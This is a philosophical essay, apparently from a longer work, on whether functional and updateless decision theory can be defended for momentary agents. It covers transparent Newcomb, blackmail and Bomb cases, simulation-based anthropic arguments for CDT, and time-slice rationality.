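The man at the cash machine can agree that the driver's scan reached the same conclusion he reaches now, and still see no reason to pay. He is already in the city, and nothing he concludes will put him back in the desert. Under premise 3, he must compare his options as if he might still be in the desert. An agent can accept the other two premises and reject this one.

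### Dependence without updatelessness, and the reverse

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories by how the agent connects its options with outcomes, as in EDT, CDT or FDT, and by whether the agent conditions on what it has observed. These two features are separate, and combining them gives six theories.

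Their graphs contain a variable *D* for the agent's decision and a variable *D̃* for its decision rule, or policy. An updateful causal or functional agent that has observed *o* picks the decision *d* with the highest value of the left-hand expression below, where *U* is utility. An updateless one picks the rule with the highest value of the right-hand expression.

$$\mathbb{E}\big(U \mid do(D=d),\ \mathrm{OBS}=o\big) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big(U \mid do(\tilde D=\tilde d)\big)$$

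The evidential versions condition on the decision or the rule instead of intervening on it. The six theories give the following advice.

| Theory | Opaque Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
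| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent problem, all three updateful theories take both boxes and all three updateless ones leave the $1,000, regardless of how they connect the agent's options with outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updatelessness, rather than a new notion of causality, explains why FDT takes one transparent box. An agent playing against a twin has no observation to set aside before choosing, so updatelessness doesn't change its choice.

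Against a predictor who is 99% accurate, an agent that follows updateful FDT takes one box if box B is opaque, because it expects $990,000 from one and $11,000 from both. If it can see that box B is full, it still believes that the prediction depended on its output as much as before, but it gives no weight to the possibility that box B is empty, which is the only case in which the dependence would have cost it the million. It therefore compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one and takes both.

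Updateful FDT and EDT have identical rows in the table, but they differ in XOR blackmail, another problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her if the house has no termites and she will respond by paying him $1,000, or if it has termites and she won't pay. Otherwise he doesn't write. His letter explains all this. EDT recommends paying, because if she learned that she had paid, she could conclude that the house has no termites. But the termites don't depend on her algorithm, and MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to recommend not paying. This requires her to hold the probability of termites fixed while she varies her output. If she varied her output first and then conditioned on the letter, she would again conclude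 that the house has no termites if she pays.

An agent using updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without relying on logical dependence. The predictor examined the agent's decision rule, so the rule is an ordinary physical cause of the prediction. The same agent defects against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because changing one agent's rule has no physical effect on the other's.

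This seems to let a momentary agent do without premise 2, but the agent still needs both premise 2 and premise 3 if it wants a reason of its own to leave the $1,000. The rule that caused the prediction is the one the agent had when the predictor examined it, and an agent standing in front of the boxes can't now cause itself to have had a different one. Choosing among policies failed to help CDT in Soares and Fallenstein's second blackmail story for the same reason. The decision rule in MacDermott and colleagues' graph has no date, so an agent that intervenes on it is working out which rule would have been best to have all along, which is an ex ante question.

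### Probabilities that the agent has left behind

Premise 3 doesn't require an agent to ignore evidence altogether. MacAskill suggests that it might. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility according to the prior, although you should obviously choose the hummus. Demski replied that an updateless agent uses the prior to judge responses to information, and the best response by that standard is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like, which here is the hummus. Setting aside an observation changes the choice only when something else depends on how the agent would respond to it, as a prediction does.

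In an essay that applies Hedden's view to updateless decision theory, DiGiovanni argues that setting aside what you have seen is a mistake even then. The essay treats you before and after you see the boxes as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one if it can. If it hasn't, the later one should do what is best given its own evidence. The later one is certain that box B contains a million dollars, and its decision can't make that any more likely.

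An updateless agent might reply that it is choosing a policy of taking one box whenever both are full, and that this policy makes the most money even from the later agent's point of view. According to DiGiovanni, the policy makes the most money only relative to the prior, which belongs to someone who doesn't know what the boxes contain. The later agent does know, so if it uses the prior anyway, it is assuming that updatelessness is correct, and the defence begs the question.

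The later agent may still be able to use the prior. It may remember having thought that box B could be empty, and it can work out what a stranger who hasn't looked ought to choose. But it lacks a reason to rely on those probabilities instead of the ones its evidence supports. Having once held them doesn't give it a reason, because under Hedden's principle of Impartiality its own past probabilities have no more authority than a stranger's.

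DiGiovanni makes a similar point about the hitchhiker. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She seems to have no reason to do it, however glad she is that her son is safe. A defender of FDT can object that nothing the driver did in the desert depended on what the mother would decide.

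But the story can easily include that dependence. Suppose the driver rescued the son only because she had simulated his mother and found that she would burn the $5. The mother's output then determined whether he lived. To treat this as a reason to burn the money now, the mother would have to give weight to the possibility that he died in the desert, even though he is standing next to her.

One reader of the essay described a position called "timeslice FDT", which keeps premise 2 and drops premise 3. Such an agent takes one box if box B is opaque. If it can see the million, it takes both, because certainty about the contents "supersedes" subjunctive dependence. Updateful FDT leads to the same choices, and MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of it. An agent that follows it would cooperate with its twin but keep the driver's $1,000. Subjunctive dependence alone doesn't justify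 more than this for a momentary agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that such an agent has reason to avoid information. They cite the standard economic view that a fully rational agent never expects new information to leave it worse off, and they criticise EDT because its followers would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent following time-slice FDT would also pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor foresees whether box B will have an opaque lid. The agent expects $990,000 with the lid and $11,000 without it, so before the prediction it would pay up to $979,000 for the lid.

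A time-slice theorist can reply that seeing the million doesn't harm the agent who sees it, since that agent takes both boxes and gains another $1,000. The loss comes from how the predictor expects such an agent to behave. More generally, being easy to inform can be a disadvantage when dealing with other people, since someone who reads their letters is easier to blackmail by post than someone who never opens them.

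### Observations the agent might have made

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Fiona ignores her evidence when she refuses to pay the mechanical blackmailer, since the letter determines which output she considers changing. They add that agents should consider that "they might have made different observations" if they had acted differently. If Fiona's algorithm refuses, she probably never receives the letter, so she shouldn't hold the letter fixed while she imagines refusing.

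In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay her $1. She predicts people's responses extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and you will never be in a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to face such demands. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you already face one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A commenter pointed out that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer made enough mistakes, as it does in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz agreed, but his example only requires a blackmailer who makes fewer mistakes than that. He also accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

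Schwarz also objects to how FDT evaluates a refusal. If the blackmailer is infallible, people who would refuse never receive the letter. So Fiona, holding the letter, evaluates refusing by imagining a situation in which nobody has asked her for money and she doesn't refuse anything.

A commenter on Schwarz's essay proposed a more ordinary case, which Schwarz then restated. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. It would tell him to return the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20. Otherwise she would have given him $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares $11 if his algorithm returns the money with $10 if it doesn't, and hands over the $9. But he has $20 in his wallet, so he knows that the $10 case in his calculation didn't happen. The commenter wondered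 whether Fred was supposed to hallucinate a smaller sum in his pocket.

Fred doesn't have to hallucinate anything, because Yudkowsky and Soares separate an agent's beliefs from the scenarios it imagines when comparing options. He still needs a reason to let the imagined $10 outweigh the $20 he believes he has. Yudkowsky and Soares say an agent should choose from a "global perspective", by asking what the whole universe would look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently. This is a natural question if the agent is the algorithm, because a function hasn't seen a wallet or a letter, although a particular run of it may have. But Fred on Friday is a particular run, and as a momentary agent he can't set aside what he has seen by identifying with a function.

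A more modest defence lets the agent set aside only the observations that depend on its output. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses this idea in terms of how the operation *do* should work in FDT. Under CDT, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so an agent can't have observed any of it before choosing, and it makes no difference whether *do* erases what the agent knows about downstream variables. It does matter under FDT, because the hitchhiker has already observed his arrival in the city, which is downstream of his algorithm's output. He keeps the money if *do* leaves that observation in place, but pays if *do* makes him forget everything downstream of his output.

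The post adopts the second definition because an FDT agent needs it to pay without a separate commitment. With this definition FDT gives its intended advice, but that isn't an independent argument for premise 3. An opponent can accept the same graph, including the arrows from the algorithm's output, and still adopt the first definition.

An agent that forgets only what is downstream of its output is also not fully updateless. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that, without a further commitment to disregard what it knows about the fact, its agent won't pay in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The agent's output doesn't influence that fact, so *do* doesn't erase the agent's knowledge of it.

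### A bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses a case called Bomb to argue that premise 3 is absurd. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again. MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking Left.

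The story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. One commenter observed that a simulation that saw no bomb would have taken Left. In that case, your response to a bomb never influenced the prediction, the note shows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* resolves this by stipulating that the predictor worked out what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left, in which case FDT recommends Left.

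Let *L* be the cost of death in dollars. If your algorithm returns "Left" when it sees a bomb, the predictor almost certainly leaves Left empty and you pay nothing, but there is a 10^-24 chance that you burn. If it returns "Right", you almost certainly find a bomb and pay $100. By the prior, returning "Left" is better when

$$10^{-24}\,L<100$$

that is, when *L* is below about $10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If death costs the equivalent of $1,000,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the hitchhiker's problem, the expected cost of returning "Left" is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. People accept much larger risks of death to save $100 whenever they drive across town for a bargain.

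One objection is that you have already seen the bomb. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the action with the most utility when you are certain of your situation and of the utility of each action. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, and FDT violates it by recommending that you die to save $100. Some people think nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but he replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

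A time-slice theorist will like Guaranteed Payoffs, because it judges your choice only by what you know when you make it. But as several commenters noticed, the principle requires the hitchhiker to keep his $1,000, so anyone who thinks he should pay has already rejected it. MacAskill can accept this result, because he holds that keeping the money can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who would pay.

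Another commenter suspected that Bomb is persuasive partly because people generally have trouble thinking about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Under FDT, you would then pay $1,000 when you could have paid $100, which is less horrifying but violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

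Demski compares the person who burns to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Losing doesn't show that the bet was foolish. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar comparison to passengers on a plane that crashed, whom we should judge by what they knew when they boarded. But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, whereas you see the bomb while you can still take Right. A passenger in your position would see the engine burning from the gate and board anyway because flying is usually safe.

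Demski also disagrees with MacAskill about what a decision problem is. In Demski's view, a problem should come with a way of predictably putting agents into it, and we should judge a theory by how its followers do under that whole arrangement. On this view, in most cases of Bomb, the predictor is right and a person who would take Left never sees a bomb. Demski compares updateless choice to planning a single-player game without requiring each move to be the best available when the player makes it. That requirement is close to what McClennen called separability, which resolute choosers also give up.

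If you forget only what depends on your output, you can't settle on a choice here. If you are sure that your algorithm returns "Left", you can infer from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake. Whether she made a mistake doesn't depend on your output, so you forget the bomb but remember the mistake. If your output were "Right", she would then have mistakenly predicted "Left" and put no bomb in the box, so "Right" looks better. But once you are sure that you return "Right", you can infer from the bomb that she predicted you correctly. If you returned "Left" and she had predicted that correctly, the box would be empty and you would save $100, so "Left" looks better again. To settle on "Left", you must also forget what you learned about the predictor from the bomb and go back to the original error rate of one in 10^24, which subjunctive dependence gives you no reason to do.

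In 2026, the decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT defended taking Left in Bomb by comparing the problem to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. Criminals therefore almost never attack companies that would refuse. Very rarely, a criminal misjudges such a company, which then refuses and loses its data. Players in many games accept a loss in one branch in return for gains in the others. According to this reply, FDT's critics judge the choice in a single branch while its defenders judge the whole policy, and the word "rational" doesn't determine which side is right.

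That describes the deadlock fairly, but a momentary agent can't take up both standpoints equally easily, because it knows which branch it is in. In MacAskill's case, you are the last person in the universe and will meet no more predictors, so refusing to pay the $100 can't earn you anything later. The savings go to versions of you who found Left empty, and you know that you aren't one of them.

The commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Guaranteed Payoffs would prevent you from cooperating with yourself across such branches. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, where you win $2 or lose $1. You can refuse to pay if you lose, but she pays your winnings only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. If you would pay, you gain 50 cents on average. Guaranteed Payoffs tells you to refuse once you have lost, so you gain nothing from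 the bet.

Counterfactual mugging doesn't even involve an agreement to bet. When the predictor asks for the $100, the agent's output also determines whether she would have given it $10,000 on tails, but the agent knows that the coin landed heads. Even if premise 2 is true without qualification, this control gives the agent a reason to pay only if it cares about what happens in a branch that it knows isn't actual. The reader who described time-slice FDT expected such an agent not to care. It might care if it were a modal realist, who believes that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and so that somebody in the tails branch really does receive the $10,000. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says that updatelessness about empirical facts fits modal realism very well.

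## Trying the argument from uncertainty about being the simulation

An agent that sees two full boxes may have a reason to leave the $1,000 even if it takes into account everything it has seen. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the simulation also sees two full boxes, so the agent can't tell from what it sees whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice affects what the predictor puts in the real box B by ordinary causation. CDT can take that effect into account without supposing that a mathematical function returns a different output from its actual one.

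*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this idea to the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which box B is opaque. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, taking only box B makes the real agent $1,000,000 richer. If it is real, taking only box B costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

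Cooper and colleagues point out that this reasoning differs from FDT's. An FDT agent treats its choice as determining both its act and the prediction. In the simulation argument, the agent affects only one of them and doesn't know which.

### Two full boxes, one of them perhaps simulated

Now let both boxes be transparent. The predictor, who never makes a mistake, simulates the agent looking at two full boxes and fills the real box B if and only if the simulation leaves the $1,000. Let *c* be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that it is the simulation.

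If it is the simulation and takes one box, the real agent will find box B full, choose in the same way and leave with $1,000,000. If it takes both, the real agent will find box B empty and leave with the $1,000 from box A. One-boxing therefore gains $999,000 for the real agent. If the agent is already the real one, one-boxing costs $1,000. It should take one box when

$$999{,}000\,c>1{,}000\,(1-c)$$

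that is, when *c* is above 0.1%. If *c* is one half, one-boxing is better by $499,000.

This agent has taken all its evidence into account. It sees what looks like a million dollars, and it would see the same thing in the simulation. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because the agent isn't certain what taking both boxes would achieve. The agent also isn't relying on the probabilities of someone who hasn't looked yet, which was DiGiovanni's complaint about updateless agents.

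An agent that expects to take both boxes has even more reason to take only one. The predictor would leave the real box B empty for such an agent, so only its simulation would see two full boxes. If the agent sees two full boxes, it should conclude that it is the simulation and take only one.

The hitchhiker's case works the same way, provided the driver scanned his brain and simulated his arrival at the cash machine. Paying gains him $999,000 if he is the simulation and costs him $1,000 if he is really in the city.

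The argument even covers counterfactual mugging, where the agent seemed to need to care about a branch it knew wasn't actual. Suppose that only when the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent being told "heads" and asked for $100. An agent told "heads" may then be the simulation, in the tails branch, where giving earns $10,000. It should give if its credence that it is the simulation is above about 1%.

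The argument assumes that the simulation has the same evidence as the real agent, since otherwise one of them could work out which it is. It also assumes that the simulation cares about what the real agent receives. A momentary agent can meet both conditions with only its present evidence and aims, so the argument doesn't require its choices to fit together over time.

### Counting the situations one might be in

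When one simulation and one real agent see the same thing, a credence of one half in being the simulation seems natural. The right credence is less obvious if the predictor doesn't always run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor for the opaque problem who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill box B. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes one box.

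The self-indication assumption, which Cooper and colleagues call generalised thirding, tells the agent to weight each situation by how often it should expect to be in it. If #(*s*) is the number of times that situation *s* occurs, the credence is

$$P(s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\#(s)]}{\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}[\#(s')]}$$

where the sum covers every situation that fits the agent's evidence. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails. It should expect each of these half a time on average, so each gets a credence of one third. The rival view, halving, keeps the credence in heads at one half, because the agent was going to face the problem however the coin landed. That leaves one quarter for being the simulation.

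With the usual amounts in the boxes, both views favour one-boxing. If box A holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $650,000. A CDT agent that uses the self-indication assumption assigns probability ⅓ to being the simulation, so it calculates that one-boxing is better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $66,667. An agent that uses halving assigns probability ¼, so its result is ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000, which makes one-boxing worse by $50,000.

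*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) gives a separate reason to worry about halving. Suppose an agent faces a situation once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember the first time. Each time, someone offers it a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. An agent with a credence of one half in heads accepts every time, and loses 45 cents on average because it loses twice on tails. An agent that uses the self-indication assumption has a credence of one third in heads and refuses.

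### Why CDT approves the best policy

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, which involves no predictor, a driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway. That exit leads home and is worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous and is worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. He is so absent-minded that at each exit he can't tell which one it is. If he always drives on, he gets 1. He does best by leaving with probability one third at each exit he reaches, which is worth 4/3 on average.

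When the driver reaches an exit, he should think it is the first with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5, because under this policy he always reaches the first and reaches the second two thirds of the time. If he supposes that any change of mind would apply at both exits, he will want to leave with probability two thirds instead of one third. But if he treats what he does at the other exit as fixed, leaving and driving on are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon his policy.

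Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds in every problem of this kind. If an agent has these credences and follows an ex ante optimal policy, it can't improve on that policy by changing a single choice while holding the others fixed. The policy is therefore *ratifiable*, meaning that CDT recommends no other act to an agent that expects to follow it.

This is because a small enough increase in the agent's chance of choosing some act changes its expected payoff by the sum of what the act would gain in each situation, weighted by how often the agent expects to be there. The self-indication assumption uses the same weights. So if another act were better according to CDT, a small shift towards it would have raised the payoff ex ante, and the policy wouldn't have been optimal. In the $400,000 case, the two policies differ by $100,000, and dividing this by the 1.5 times the agent expects to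 choose gives CDT's figure of $66,667.

A 2016 proof by an AI alignment researcher connects this result with updateless decision theory (UDT). It covers agents that have no memory and choose based only on their current observation, which may differ between situations. If the predictor simulates the agent, both versions of Newcomb's problem fit this description, and so does counterfactual mugging. In all such environments, CDT with the self-indication assumption permits every policy that is optimal ex ante, which is the kind of policy UDT is meant to find.

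Cooper and colleagues also restate Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 theorem that, in such problems, CDT approves a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would increase the expected payoff ex ante.

### Worse policies that CDT also approves

A policy can pass that test without being the best. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should never leave. But if he expects to leave whenever he can, he knows that any exit he reaches is the first. If he drove past it, he would leave at the second and get 0. Leaving now gets him 1, so according to CDT he should leave.

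CDT even permits the worst policy available, driving on with probability one quarter, which is worth only 0.875. At an exit, a driver with this policy assigns credence 4/5 to being at the first exit and calculates that leaving and driving on are both worth 0.8, so he has no reason to change.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that the policies CDT approves are exactly the points that meet the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. The best policy meets these conditions, but so can a policy that is only better than those close to it, or even one that is worse than those close to it. Methods that improve a policy by small steps can find an approved policy. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions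 are easy to check.

The difference matters in MacAskill's Bomb, where the long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you. Assume that the simulation also saw a bomb in Left, and that death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. If you expect to take Right on seeing a bomb, both you and the simulation will see one, and your credence that you are the simulation should be about one half. Taking Left would save the real you $100 if you are the simulation, but would cost you an extra $999,900 if you are real. So, given that expectation, Right is the better choice under CDT.

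Now suppose you expect to take Left. The predictor then puts a bomb in front of the real you only when she makes one of her very rare mistakes. Since you see a bomb, you are almost certainly the simulation. If you took Right, the predictor would put a real bomb in front of someone who is going to take Left. So CDT approves of taking Left as well.

Judged ex ante, Left has almost no expected loss, while Right costs $100. But on this argument, someone who already expects to take Right has no reason to do anything else. Anyone who thinks it absurd to burn to death to save $100 may welcome this result, but it is a problem for a defender who wants every momentary agent to act as it would have committed itself to act. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem by comparing whole policies, whereas a momentary agent using CDT compares single acts, given what it expects itself to do.

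Piccione and Rubinstein also question holding the other choices fixed. Someone at an exit might reasonably think that whatever he decides now, he would decide again in the same position. They find both assumptions appealing but consider neither "universally valid". Tewolde and colleagues show that an agent that makes the second assumption can also approve the best policy, but it needs EDT and a version of halving. The right credence for a momentary agent therefore seems to depend on its decision theory, which may look suspicious to someone who thinks evidence alone should determine credences.

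### Consciousness and selfishness

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) reports hearing the simulation argument from many supporters of FDT and finds it bizarre. The blogger's first reason is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who knows they are conscious can rule out being the simulation.

Contrary to one reply, an unconscious simulation could be a good predictor even if consciousness affects what the agent chooses. A program without experiences could still process the sentence "I am conscious, so I am real" and return "both boxes", correctly predicting the conscious agent's choice. And if being rational means doing what makes sense from one's own perspective, as time-slice theorists tend to think, the agent doesn't share its evidence with a program that has no perspective.

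The objection therefore succeeds against an agent that is sure the simulation is unconscious. But few people could be sure that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce their reasoning is unconscious. Let *d* be the agent's probability that the simulation is conscious. There are then *d* conscious simulations on average for every real agent, so the self-indication assumption gives *c* = *d*/(1 + *d*). In the transparent problem, an agent that expects to take one box should do so if *d* is above 1 in 999. If the difference in stakes were smaller, the agent would need to be more confident that the simulation is conscious.

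Cooper and colleagues suggest a bolder reply, that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the agent is certain that something will act exactly as the agent does, it could then treat that thing as a copy of itself. This makes consciousness irrelevant, but the agent then has to take seriously the possibility of being something that may have no point of view.

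Bentham's Bulldog also objects that decision theory generally assumes self-interest. A selfish simulation would not care about a stranger outside the computer who happens to resemble it. It gains nothing by getting the real box filled, so it might as well take both boxes in case it is real.

Many agents aren't selfish in this way. Someone who wants the million for a children's hospital will want the hospital to get it, whoever hands it over. Even a largely selfish agent may care enough about the real agent to one-box. If *c* is one half, one-boxing is better as long as the agent values a dollar for the real agent at more than 1/999 of a dollar for itself.

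The idea of a selfish momentary agent is also odd. If the man at the cash machine is strictly a time slice, he won't be there to spend the $1,000 he keeps. He cares about the later time slice who will spend it. If he can care about that slice, he can also care about the man outside the simulation.

But time-slice rationality doesn't require him to, because it leaves his aims open, and he may care only about whoever inherits his own body. Suppose someone copies such a man, then lets one copy choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. Before the copying, the man would want the chooser to pick the two scoops, since he might be the one who gets them. Afterwards, the chooser takes the one scoop for himself. For agents with aims like these, the best choice at the moment differs from the best commitment even if their credences are right.

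### Predictors who don't simulate and agents who know who they are

The simulation argument covers fewer predictors than FDT does. An ordinary driver who reads a man's face doesn't run a simulation of him at the cash machine, so the man would be foolish to think that he might be a simulation. Or suppose a predictor reads an AI's source code and proves, without running it, that the AI will take one box. Her result depends on the function that the AI computes, so FDT recommends one-boxing. But her proof doesn't simulate anyone seeing the boxes, so an AI that knows how she works can be sure that it is real, and CDT recommends taking both.

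Soares's imaginary predictor Omicron raises the same difficulty, because anyone who notices they have memories and sensations can tell they aren't Omicron's model.

Even twins who reason identically can tell themselves apart by something trivial. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear differently coloured shoes. Suppose shoe colour has no effect on how either twin reasons, so they always choose alike. A twin who looks down still knows which one she is and that her act won't causally affect the other's, so under CDT she should defect.

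Cooper and colleagues try to extend the argument to such cases by letting an agent give some credence to being anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, even if that thing doesn't simulate the agent. The more strongly the thing's behaviour responds to small changes in the policy, the more credence the agent gives to being it. They prove that a CDT agent with these credences approves every ex ante optimal policy as long as the dependence is smooth.

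The credences are hard to take literally, however. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first decision. Dorothea assigns probability ⅓ to being herself under one permissible set of credences and ⅙ under another. Both sets support cooperating, which is the best policy, but Dorothea has no real doubt about who she is, and nothing in her evidence favours either number. Cooper and colleagues write that "we are looking for beliefs that justify good policies", whereas a time-slice theorist wants beliefs that the agent's evidence supports.

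The extension also differs from FDT on which kinds of dependence count. Cooper and colleagues judge policies ex ante by EDT's standard and leave open how the dependence arises. If a predictor relies on a gene that merely correlates with one-boxing, the best policy by their standard is still to take one box, while FDT recommends taking both.

The extension fails if a tiny change in policy can suddenly change the prediction. Suppose a predictor works out the agent's exact chance of taking one box, and fills an opaque box B if that chance is at least 50%. The best policy is to take one box exactly half the time, which is worth $1,000,500 on average. CDT permits randomising only if both acts look equally good. The agent's credence that its act determines the prediction would therefore have to be just high enough to offset the $1,000 it could gain by also taking box A. If box A held $2,000, the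 best policy would be the same, but that credence would have to be about twice as high. A reasonable belief about who one is can't depend on how much money is in a box. Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this. No theory of such beliefs can make CDT permit the best policy in every problem with sudden jumps if it meets two modest conditions: an agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

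## Checking whether a requirement across time comes back in

If the driver only studied the hitchhiker's face, the hitchhiker can't suspect that he is a simulation, so any reason he has to pay must come from the three numbered premises. These premises describe how an agent should reason when it chooses, and none mentions a promise or a plan. Even if all three are true, a requirement across time could still enter through the reasons for accepting premise 3, the probabilities the agent uses once it sets aside what it has seen, or the assumption that it still runs the algorithm the predictor examined.

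We can check for a requirement across time by comparing two agents whose present minds are identical but whose pasts differ. If the defence implies that they should choose differently, it depends on more than how they are now.

### Judging the agent beforehand

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment that an agent should predictably leave the $1,000 because it would have bound itself to do so. But being predictable helps the agent only if the predictor can tell what it will do before she fills the boxes, and an agent in front of two full boxes already has that benefit. The argument therefore gives an earlier agent a reason to want a later self who leaves the $1,000, which is an ex ante assessment of the later self. A defender could reply that, by premise 2, the later self also controls the prediction. But the later self knows how the prediction turned out, so it needs premise 3 to give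 any weight to the prediction that wasn't made, and premise 3 is what the argument was meant to support.

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011), which deals with agents who can't tell which of several copies or awakenings they are, explicitly assumes consistency over time. One reason for this assumption is that outsiders can exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably, by trading the same thing back and forth with it at a profit. Another is that an agent can often enforce a later decision by leaving money in escrow, making a public promise or rewriting its own code. The assumption concerns an agent's ability to commit itself to a future decision. A time-slice theorist has no objection to an agent that has used this ability, but merely having the ability doesn't give an agent a reason to be consistent over time.

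The point about exploitation resembles a diachronic Dutch book argument, according to which someone is irrational because their choices over time add up to a loss. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects such arguments on the grounds that a sequence of actions is never one of a person's options.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from the value of information is that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. This argument also relies on evaluating the agent ex ante, because only an agent that hasn't seen the boxes would buy one. FDT agents never pay to avoid information, which they describe as a side effect of acting as one would have precommitted to act. So this argument adds little to the argument from precommitment.

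Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its code at noon on Monday. It will program itself to take one box against any predictor who examines it after noon, because the new code will cause her to fill box B. But it will still take both boxes against a predictor who examined it that morning, since the new code can't affect what she saw. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that such inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses.

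This demand doesn't separate FDT from CDT at the moment of choice, though it can look synchronic because it concerns what an agent's theory now recommends about rewriting the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Fiona, holding the blackmail letter, has no desire to switch to CDT for the occasion. Carl, holding the same letter, has no desire to switch to FDT either, because CDT advises rewriting oneself only for future problems. The two differ before the blackmailer makes her prediction, when Carl would pay to become someone who refuses. A time-slice theorist can accept this. Under Hedden's principle of Impartiality, Carl's later self is much like another person, and it can be sensible to want other people to reason badly, as a trade union might want a negotiator who is too stubborn for his own good.

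Their argument from utility, which supports their other arguments, includes a story about a parent. They say that any parent, whichever decision theory they accept, would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. If another theory were correct, loving parents might have to hide their decision theory textbooks. But the parent is considering all the predictors the daughter might meet and hoping for a disposition that serves her well on average. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. MacAskill would want his daughter to follow CDT if the predictor had died long ago and he could see what was in the boxes.

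### What counts as doing better

The claim that FDT agents do better can mean several things. For example, two agents might face the transparent Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor. One leaves the $1,000 if both boxes are full and takes both boxes if box B is empty, while the other always takes both.

| What is scored | Leaves the $1,000 when both are full | Always takes both |
|---|---|---|
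| A single choice with box B full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A single choice with box B empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The average over everyone who plays | $990,010 | $11,000 |

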